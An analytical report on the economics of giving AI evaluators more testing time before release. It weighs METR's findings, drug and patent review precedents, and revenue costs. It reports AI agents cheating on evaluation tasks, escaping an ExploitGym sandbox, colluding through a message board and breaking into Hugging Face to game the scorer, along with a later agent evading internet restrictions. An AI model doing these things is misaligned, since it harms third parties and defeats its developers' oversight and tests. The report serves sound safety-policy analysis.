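The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. Running the same tasks for another week might have narrowed the statistical uncertainty but would not have settled how to count cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR would have needed new tasks that were longer and harder to cheat on, and evaluators would have to build these before the next model arrived.

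METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. Extra information from a developer can therefore help evaluators reach a decision when more testing would not, but it also makes them more dependent on the developer.

### How much calendar time can computing replace?

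A larger computing budget shortens an evaluation only if the work can run in parallel. Evaluators can give a model 20 separate attempts at a task on the same day if their usage limit allows it. They cannot speed up a single long attempt this way, because each step depends on the one before.

The Substack author joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that many short attempts can match the success of a longer one. McFadyen and colleagues found that using many short attempts worked best for question-and-answer benchmarks and least well for tasks such as hacking and software work, where the model has to change files or systems over many steps. For these tasks, a five-day testing window can limit the results even if computing is free.

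More computing power also cannot replace the people who design the tests. The token-budget experiments all started with finished tasks and working software, so the measured gains show only how much evaluators can miss by stopping a model too early, and don't include dangers that nobody had time to write a test for.

### False alarms

More time can also show that an apparent danger is not real. If METR had counted cheating as success, it would have reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks at least 24 times as long as it estimated with its usual method. METR had to identify the cheating, and its result still depended on how well it did so. Evaluators in a hurry may not have time to check for cheating.

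An invented example shows why false alarms matter for release decisions. Suppose that 5 out of 100 models have a serious flaw, and that evaluators detect 63% of these flaws but raise a false alarm for 10% of the sound models. They would raise about three correct alarms and nine or ten false ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be real. If they spent another few days repeating the tests that gave suspicious results, and this reduced the false-alarm rate to 2%, about 62% of the alarms would be real.

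Evaluators who use extra time only to add tests will raise more false alarms. If one test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly flag about one sound model in 100. With 20 such tests, all independent, about 18 in 100 would be wrongly flagged at least once. Evaluators need to divide the time between looking for new problems and checking the ones they seem to have found.

A tight deadline can also lead a developer to ignore a correct warning. Bova and colleagues warn that staff may dismiss an early sign of danger as a false positive and then spend the remaining time justifying the dismissal. The developer could then release a model with a flaw that its evaluators had already found. Setting aside a few days to confirm results could prevent both this and needless delays.

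### Deadlines and workloads in other fields

Drug regulation provides a better-known test of what deadlines do. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) studied drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed under deadlines introduced in 1992. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. Those approved close to a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

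These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. But difficult cases may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, in which case some of the extra problems would have occurred anyway. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of faster review.

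In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) followed the same US patent examiners through a series of promotions, which reduce the time examiners get per application. With less time, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Promoted examiners also have more experience, which would normally be expected to improve their work.

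Auditors face similar time pressure each busy season because many companies end their financial year in December. In *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, Dennis López and Gary Peters (2012) found signs of lower-quality audits where more of an auditor's work fell in the busy season. Those auditors' clients had larger unexplained accounting adjustments and were more likely to just meet or beat an earnings target. This evidence is indirect, since a company can have unusual accounts for legitimate reasons.

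The three studies support the view that hurried reviewers miss more. The audit result is also a reason for concern about months like July 2026, when several developers released models close together. But the sizes of the effects do not carry over to AI. Patent examiners apply a fairly stable procedure to many applications, while AI evaluators often have to invent one for each new capability. Drug regulators can also refuse approval, but most AI evaluators can only report what they found.

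Researchers in those fields also have better data because they can follow hundreds of drugs or patents for years and count the failures. The testing window is known for far fewer frontier AI releases, and developers may fix a flaw without disclosing when they found it.

### What this means for another week of testing

In the inequality from the first section, d is the chance that evaluators find a still-undetected flaw in another week of testing. It probably starts low while they prepare their tests, rises once the tests work, and then falls as the evaluators run out of new things to try.

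Suppose, as an invented example, that one week of testing has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw and each doubling of the time adds 10 percentage points. This borrows the logarithmic pattern from the experiments on computing, though nobody has shown that calendar time follows it. With a 5% chance of a flaw before testing begins and avoidable harm of $10 billion, the expected value of additional testing would be:

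| Additional testing | Chance of having found the flaw | Chance of finding it in this period, if still undetected | Expected value per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | Rises from 30% to 40% | 14% | $50 million |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | Rises from 40% to 50% | 17% over two weeks | $25 million |
| Weeks 5 to 8 | Rises from 50% to 60% | 20% over four weeks | $12.5 million |

The value of each extra week of testing halves each time the testing period doubles. If waiting costs $20 million a week, testing is worth continuing through the fourth week but not to the eighth. A developer that skips the second week saves $20 million but gives up a benefit of $50 million. Even after eight weeks, evaluators would miss 40% of such flaws, so developers would still need safeguards and monitoring.

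The returns would fall more slowly if evaluators used the extra week to build a new kind of test, but could fall almost to zero if they repeated old tests that a model had already mastered or could recognise. The value of d therefore depends on how evaluators plan to use the week, and a developer should ask for that plan before deciding whether to wait.

Evaluators can also learn something about d from their own results. If success is still rising with the token budget when testing ends, the score is a lower bound and a larger budget would probably reveal more. If success has levelled off under several methods, more of the same testing is less likely to help. AISI is working on minimum budgets for an informative result and on ways to predict high-budget performance from runs with smaller budgets. Reliable predictions would let evaluators with only five days estimate some of what they would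 have found in 20.

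## What has postponed safety work cost so far?

The value of another week of testing also depends on H, the harm that a developer avoids by finding a flaw before it does damage. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during their developers' tests. The developers then spent weeks investigating, rebuilding systems and adding protections. These incidents give some evidence about H, although only a few of the costs have published figures.

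### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI measures hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness. The agents work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI ran these tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a very persistent research model that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got out through a service that supplied them with software packages. They broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, between 11 and 13 July.

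Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages through the package service, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve by permitted means, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

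OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to exchange messages in June | 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | 14 |
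| 5 July | After the package service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July | 6 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on before the breach. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. When it rebuilt the service in July, the managers responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

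### Which safeguards were missing?

OpenAI runs hacking tests without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, because the classifiers would hide what the model can do. The sandbox then has to provide most of the protection, and the sandbox in this test depended on a shared service that had undiscovered flaws.

OpenAI already had other safeguards but had not extended them to this kind of work. It monitored models' chains of thought (their written reasoning) mainly when staff used agents for coding. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product reduced agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99%.

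The company ran these tests itself, after the event. The scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked, so their investigation provides no independent check. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since responders received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

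### What other organisations lost

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 parts of the live data-processing system. They also copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models or datasets. The only customer-facing data they reached was five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

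The cleanup was much larger than the known data loss. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* says the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Its source is a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, with input from Hugging Face. The agents had left test code throughout the company's systems, and staff struggled to tell it apart from malicious code, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about. Hugging Face also replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists.

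Other companies' safeguards made it harder for Hugging Face to analyse the attack. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million to fund cyber defence across the Hugging Face community, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to pay when the article appeared. The request is a poor estimate of the damage, because the actual cost to Hugging Face could be far below $100 million. The company has not published a figure for its staff time, forensic work or lost business.

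The agents also got into an account at an organisation that OpenAI does not name and into software run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI found no evidence of further damage to the unnamed organisation, and Modal said its own platform was not compromised. The incident had one benefit for outsiders, because OpenAI reported the flaws in the package service to its developer, JFrog, which could then fix them for other customers before criminals found them.

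After the breach, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases of its models breaking into real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) treats these cases as a sign of an industry-wide problem. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Somebody had to inspect and clean those systems, but Anthropic's disclosure did not include the cost of that work.

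Goyal and colleagues also mention a breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI agents, again without giving a cost. The breach involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. After a breach like this, the site's operator has to find out whether anyone's records were exposed, which can be expensive even if none were.

### What the investigation used up

For the outside investigation, three researchers spent six days on seven agreed questions. Their salaries cost an estimated $35,000, and they used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

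Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. A team of three could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. They warn that the model made mistakes they did not notice for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

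The original plan allowed only two days. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and they say the extra data they received greatly improved the report. But the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. METR has said a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A short investigation saves money at first, but a developer that misunderstands the cause may later have to pay for a similar incident.

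OpenAI's own investigation cost much more. Experts told Fortune that the computing alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI has not confirmed the amount.

| Cost of the Hugging Face breach and the changes that followed | Who bears it | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for OpenAI's investigation | OpenAI | $4 million to $15 million, estimated by outside experts |
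| Computing for the outside investigation | OpenAI, through free credits | About $400,000 |
| New controls on training | OpenAI | About 20% more computing for some parts of training |
| Rebuilding OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI | None known |
| Research stopped or delayed | OpenAI | None known |
| Cleanup and forensic work | Hugging Face | No dollar figure; about a third of its infrastructure rebuilt |
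| Checks by other affected organisations | Those organisations | None known |

The dollar figures all cover computing that OpenAI paid for, so an estimate of H based on them would leave out everything that happened to third parties.

The extra 20% could eventually become the largest cost. It would exceed the highest estimate for the investigation if a company spent more than $75 million on the affected parts of training. But most of it is the cost of safety work, not of postponing it, because OpenAI would have needed the same computing if it had introduced the controls a year earlier. OpenAI also told reporters that the controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach. The costs of the investigation, the cleanup and the halted research do belong in H.

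### Work stopped and redone

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on 20 July and began rebuilding the affected computer cluster, database and storage. On 25 July it stopped using or further training the research model behind most of the attack and any models derived from it. OpenAI had already paid to train these models.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Fortune reports that new security controls had required "substantial engineering work", and OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

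The controls did not prevent another pause. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The August pause was therefore not a lasting solution, though it may have made the September incident smaller or easier to detect.

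Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the tests found the flaw before the public was exposed to it. OpenAI still lost the revenue from the release and would have to redo some of the training. It might have avoided some of these losses if it had found the behaviour earlier in training.

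Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If we assume each engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, their time costs about $1.4 million a week. Anthropic would have paid their salaries anyway, so it lost the other work they would have done.

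Halting outside evaluations also leaves more work undone if release dates stay the same. A developer that hurriedly repairs its test environment may therefore learn less about its next model.

### Would more time or more staff have helped?

Both might have helped OpenAI, though neither would have been enough. The best opportunity was probably in early July. OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, but it resumed hacking tests the day after rebuilding the service. If OpenAI had spent a week studying the old service's files, it could have found the message board, because agents had been leaving notes there since May. The research model that drove most of the attack was not meant for release, so the delay would have slowed OpenAI's research without reducing its sales.

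A rough calculation with invented probabilities shows how much it could be worth spending to investigate an alert like the one on 27 June. Suppose the alert had a 10% chance of leading to a serious breach, and a proper investigation had a 50% chance of preventing one. If a breach costs only $4 million, the lowest estimate for OpenAI's computing, the investigation is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $200,000. At METR's top advertised salary, that would pay for about 20 weeks of one researcher's time. If only one such alert in 100 led to a breach, an investigation would still be worth about two weeks of the researcher's salary. People who know how an incident ended tend to overestimate how clear the warnings were.

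More staff would not necessarily have helped on 27 June. Responders investigated the alert and correctly linked it to an evaluation, but did not think it was serious enough to stop the run. One team had seen messages between agents in May, but the people handling the July incident did not know the significance of those messages. That was a failure to pass on information, which can be harder in a large company than in a small one.

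The impossible tasks are more clearly a matter of time and staff. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If an expert needed a day per task, checking all 198 would take about 40 working weeks. OpenAI could have removed them without checking, but some may be solvable but very difficult, and evaluators need difficult tasks to find the limit of a model's ability.

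Longer tests could also have made matters worse. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. A larger token budget therefore reveals more hacking ability but also gives an agent more opportunity to escape, so developers need to improve containment before they extend their hacking tests.

Misconfiguration caused Anthropic's three cases. A few hours spent checking the test settings beforehand might have prevented them, while longer testing with the same settings would only have increased the exposure. Anthropic didn't find the cases until July, so more staff could still have limited the damage by reading the logs sooner.

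Even good containment may not last. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than the people building the box. If he is right, spending more on the same controls will prevent fewer incidents as models improve, and developers will have to keep creating new controls.

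### From test scores to expected damage

A developer deciding whether to wait has to use test results to estimate the damage a future incident could cause. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that do this for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues ask experts what a given benchmark score implies about real-world risk. Barrett and colleagues divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimate how much AI would help with each step.

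Barrett and colleagues get their estimates from Delphi panels, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Some of the panels are made up of people, and others are simulated by language models. Simulated panels are cheaper and faster, which matters when evaluators have only five days, and Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that such panels can forecast nearly as accurately as people.

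An invented example shows how such an estimate works. Suppose an attack has three steps, and all of them must succeed:

| Step | Chance of success without the new model | Chance of success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Spread to other machines | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Steal or lock the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The model raises the chance of a successful attack by 0.08. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success causes $2 million of damage, the extra damage is:

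**1,000 × 0.08 × $2 million = $160 million a year**

Suppose the experts are 90% sure of each of the three inputs to within a factor of two for the number of attempts and the increase in success, and a factor of three for the damage per success. If the errors are independent, they will tend to partly cancel out, and the 90% range for the result is about $37 million to $700 million. If all three inputs were wrong in the same direction by those factors, the result would be as low as $13 million or as high as $1.9 billion.

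This is the damage over a year. If the developer would discover and stop the misuse four weeks after release anyway, H is only about $12 million (roughly $3 million to $54 million). A developer that loses $20 million for each week of delay could not tell from this estimate whether one more week would justify the loss, even if that week were certain to reveal the problem.

A hurried evaluation can distort the damage estimate before experts see the test results. Suppose testers stop the model too early and conclude that it does not help attackers spread to other machines. The chance of success with the model then appears to be 0.12 (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5), and the estimated damage falls from $160 million to $40 million. The experts might give a narrow range around the wrong number, because they account for uncertainty about what the results mean but not for what the testers missed.

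The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit this calculation because no criminal chose to attack. For such cases, the number of attempts would have to be the number of large test runs multiplied by the chance that agents escape from a run and cause damage. Counting the 700 attacking agents as 700 independent incidents would be wrong, since they worked together and shared what they learned.

With so few known cases, that chance is very hard to estimate. If a company had one serious breach in 100 comparable test runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Better records would narrow this range, but developers do not always have to report these incidents. California's SB 53 requires reports only of critical safety incidents, a narrow category covering death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues point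 out that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify.

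## What does a later release cost, and who pays?

The other side of the inequality is C, the cost of waiting. For the developer, C is easier to estimate than the harm from a missed finding, because much about OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is now public. The losses to users and the general public during a delay are much less certain.

### Four weeks of lost sales

OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was about $50 billion in September, not the nearly $70 billion, or about $190 million a day, that Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that investors had reached the higher number by taking an August figure of $40 billion and adding the 70% growth that OpenAI later told them about. Revenue was much the same at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to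 Increase Revenue*. OpenAI calculates annual recurring revenue from its active subscriptions and a yearly projection of recent usage.

Revenue over a whole quarter is a firmer basis. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic took in about $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, though the two companies have counted revenue differently.

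Suppose a new model would add 10% to its developer's revenue (an assumption), and the developer releases it 28 days late:

| Basis | Revenue per day | All revenue over 28 days | The new model's 10% over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at $70 billion a year (since corrected) | $192 million | $5.4 billion | $537 million |
| OpenAI at $50 billion a year | $137 million | $3.8 billion | $384 million |
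| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $109 million | $3.0 billion | $304 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $183 million | $5.1 billion | $511 million |

The third column multiplies daily revenue by the length of the delay, which greatly overstates the cost because customers keep paying for the older models. The last column is still too high, since a developer that sells less also spends less. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run Claude for its customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware. After partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents. If OpenAI's margins were similar, it would lose between $253 million and $326 million.

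A delay only postpones some of these sales. A company that wants a new model to rewrite its old software will still want to next month, so the developer loses little more than a month's interest. But a company that uses a model to answer its customers' questions won't need twice as many answers next month to make up for the delay. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. A delay could therefore permanently cost Anthropic a large share of a new model's early sales. If half of OpenAI's $384 million were only deferred, OpenAI would still lose the other $192 million.

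The 10% is the weakest number in this estimate, because two recent launches had very different results. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, although it also cut prices and sold more AI agents that quarter. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that GPT-6.2, which came out on 17 November, brought no immediate jump in revenue. Two weeks is a short time to judge a launch, and OpenAI mistakenly undercharged most users for the new model at first.

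OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra instead of launching it in October gives a rough idea of what a missing release costs. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed flat in October and November, and ended nearly 20% below its internal outlook. People familiar with the matter mostly blame the weak debut of GPT-6.2, but that model was not on sale until mid-November. The outlook must have been around $62 billion, so the gap was about $12 billion a year, or $920 million over 28 days. If the missing model caused the whole gap, the delay cost more than twice the $384 million in the table. That estimate is probably too high, since the outlook may have been too optimistic and rivals were also competing for customers. The flat revenue also supports the idea that older models keep selling.

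### Idle computers and busy staff

AI developers book computing capacity years ahead. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, much of which it must pay for even if it goes unused. But its customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. An unused month of computing cannot be saved for later, and the chips lose value as better ones arrive.

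At present, little of this capacity would be idle during a delay. Anthropic runs its computers as one pool for training, research and customers, and says customer demand has consistently exceeded what it can supply. Chips set aside for a delayed model could be used to serve an older one or for research. The company can also keep using the new model internally, unless the safety concern applies to internal use too.

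The shortage of computing does make it more harmful to delay a more efficient model. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. If each task needed 40% less computing, the same chips could do two-thirds more tasks. Holding back such a model would then leave some customers without service, even though the older model was still on sale.

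Idle computing could become a larger cost later. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $1.4 billion every 28 days. If a 28-day delay idled 5% of that capacity (an invented share), it would cost about $69 million. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will average $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. At that rate, idling 5% for 28 days would cost about $395 million.

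Adding this sum to the full lost revenue would count the same costs twice. The developer owes the money for the chips whether or not the release is delayed, so a delay costs only what the chips would have earned. An estimate of lost revenue that doesn't subtract serving costs already includes them.

Staff time costs very little by comparison. If ten employees each cost the company $500,000 a year and spend 28 days supporting outside evaluators, their time costs about $384,000, a thousandth of OpenAI's lost revenue in the 10% case. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may have few people who know how to give outsiders secure access, and that those people may be busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and using common standards, so the two sides spend less time negotiating terms.

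### What a lost lead is worth

The strongest commercial argument against waiting is that a rival may launch a better model first. Up to June 2026, the median leader on Epoch AI's capabilities index kept the top place for only about seven weeks. If better models appear at random at that pace, the chance that one overtakes a finished but unreleased model is:

**1 − 0.5^(weeks of delay ÷ 7)**

The chance of losing the lead is 9% after one week, 33% after four and 70% after 12. The chance of losing it to a competitor is lower if some leaders were overtaken by their own developer's next model.

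Losing the lead could cost far more than four weeks of sales because customers tend to spend more over time. By September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even counting those who spent less or left. When a customer chooses a rival during a delay, the developer may lose years of growing revenue. If, hypothetically, a lost lead had reduced Anthropic's third-quarter growth by five percentage points, its revenue would have been $580 million lower that quarter, and the loss would have continued until it won the customers back.

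Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, believes something like this happened. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems with one Anthropic model's data retention, and claims that usage dips in summer. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation. Whatever the cause, Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months. A developer can fall behind for a while and recover, as OpenAI did that quarter.

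Slower growth can also make it harder to raise money. OpenAI recently cut the size and target valuation of its latest funding round, and some of its investors are more worried about its finances than before. It has around $750 billion in computing commitments through the end of the decade. But it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, over 300 times the $384 million in the 10% case. It could afford many four-week delays, though it might not be able to afford a long period without growth.

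Anthropic's IPO is weak evidence that investors tolerate some delay. The company disclosed that it had put off the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It then raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. But investors were judging the whole company, and they might have paid more without the delay.

### What users lose

Most estimates of AI's benefits are projections, but a few studies have measured them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. Because some workers got the assistant later, the study shows fairly directly how much productivity is lost to a delay.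 But it compares having an assistant with having none, whereas users waiting for a new model still have the previous one.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it was worth about $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, or $7.4 billion every 28 days. If a new model raised that value by 10% for every user, a 28-day delay would cost them $740 million. If only a quarter of users would have switched to it, the cost would be about $190 million. Both figures leave out businesses and other countries, and people use AI much more now than in 2024.

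Users can be wrong about how much they benefit. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but the result is still a good reason to rely on measured output rather than users' own estimates of a model's value.

### Faster drug reviews

The best-measured precedent for trading speed against safety comes from US drug regulation. The 1992 law behind the FDA's review deadlines also let the agency charge drug companies fees and spend the money on more reviewers. Reviews became faster. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated what patients and companies gained from this and what unsafe drugs cost:

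| Effect | Dollars | Equivalent life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to consumers | $7 billion to $20 billion | 70,000 to 200,000 |
| Gain to drug companies | $7 billion to $11 billion | 70,000 to 110,000 |
| Total gain | $14 billion to $31 billion | 140,000 to 310,000 |
| Loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe, at most | – | About 56,000 |

The total gain is 2.5 to 5.5 times the highest estimate of the loss. The life-years gained are a dollar estimate divided by $100,000 per life-year, not a count of extra years that patients were observed to live. Drug companies' profits make up a third to a half of the total gain. If only consumers' gains are included, converted at the same rate, the lowest estimate of the gain is only a quarter above the highest estimate of the loss.

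The estimate of the loss is deliberately high because it attributes all the harm from the withdrawn drugs to faster reviews, even though the FDA would have approved some of those drugs anyway. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Mary Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) linked faster reviews with more reports of serious side effects among new drugs generally. Work by Carpenter and colleagues on approvals just before a deadline also suggests that some of the extra speed reduced safety.

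In a 2003 study, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that FDA review times depended mainly on the number of staff, and that it mattered little whether fees or taxes paid for them. The FDA's faster reviews under user fees are therefore a better argument for hiring more people to test AI models than for testing the models less.

The ratio of gains to losses for drugs does not apply to AI. A patient with no other treatment may lose months of life to a slow review, while most people waiting for a new AI model can use an older one or a rival's. Unsafe drugs mainly harm the people who take them, and the harm largely ends when the drug is withdrawn. A dangerous AI model can harm people who have never used it, and its developer cannot recall it if the weights are public.

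### Protection that arrives later

The users who have to wait for a later release include people who defend computer systems. A new model might help defenders find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them, so a delay can leave other people exposed to attack. But attackers have to wait too, unless they can get a similar model elsewhere.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines this problem mathematically. Well-resourced attackers might steal a model, copy its abilities through repeated queries or use a comparable foreign one. Many defenders do not have these options. If each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that one of its members has found one after t years is:

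**1 − e^(−λt)**

Commey starts by assuming that sophisticated attackers obtain substitutes for a restricted model at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. On these assumptions, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after one year of restriction. After a 28-day delay, only 7% and 5% would, so nearly everyone on both sides would still be waiting and the attackers' advantage in access would be small. The worry that restriction mainly hurts defenders is much more serious for models that stay restricted for a year.

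Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them. If a rival has already released a similar model, sophisticated attackers may need days instead of a year, and holding the new model back would do little to stop them. Amateur attackers would be delayed the most because they have few other ways to get a powerful model. Equal access would also affect attackers and defenders differently, since a defender may take weeks to install a repair and an attacker needs only one unrepaired system.

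### Private and social costs

The gap between the developer's loss and society's depends on how many customers switch to a rival during the delay, because part of the developer's loss is then the rival's gain. An example based on the 28-day delay shows how much this matters. The new model's sales would have been $384 million, and running it would have cost 15% of that. Suppose that users value the model at twice what they pay, and that a rival's model gives them 90% of that value at the same price and running cost. The figures are in millions of dollars:

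| Share of sales that goes to a rival | Developer loses | Rival gains | Users lose | Society loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 0 | 384 | 710 |
| 60% | 326 | 196 | 200 | 330 |
| 90% | 326 | 294 | 108 | 140 |

The developer loses the same amount in every case, while society's loss ranges from less than half that amount to more than twice that amount. If rivals are short of computing power too, fewer customers will be able to switch. A rival's model may also have an undetected flaw, in which case customers who switch to it will still face some of the danger.

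Some of the revenue a developer loses by delaying a release is not a loss to society. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of these customers were dangerous, but if a delay keeps criminals from using a new model, the developer loses sales and the public is safer.

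Harm from a missed finding is divided differently again. Commey describes the goal of a private laboratory as:

**profit − χ × harm**

Here χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory bears. Some of the rest can fall on rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and Anthropic's own business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

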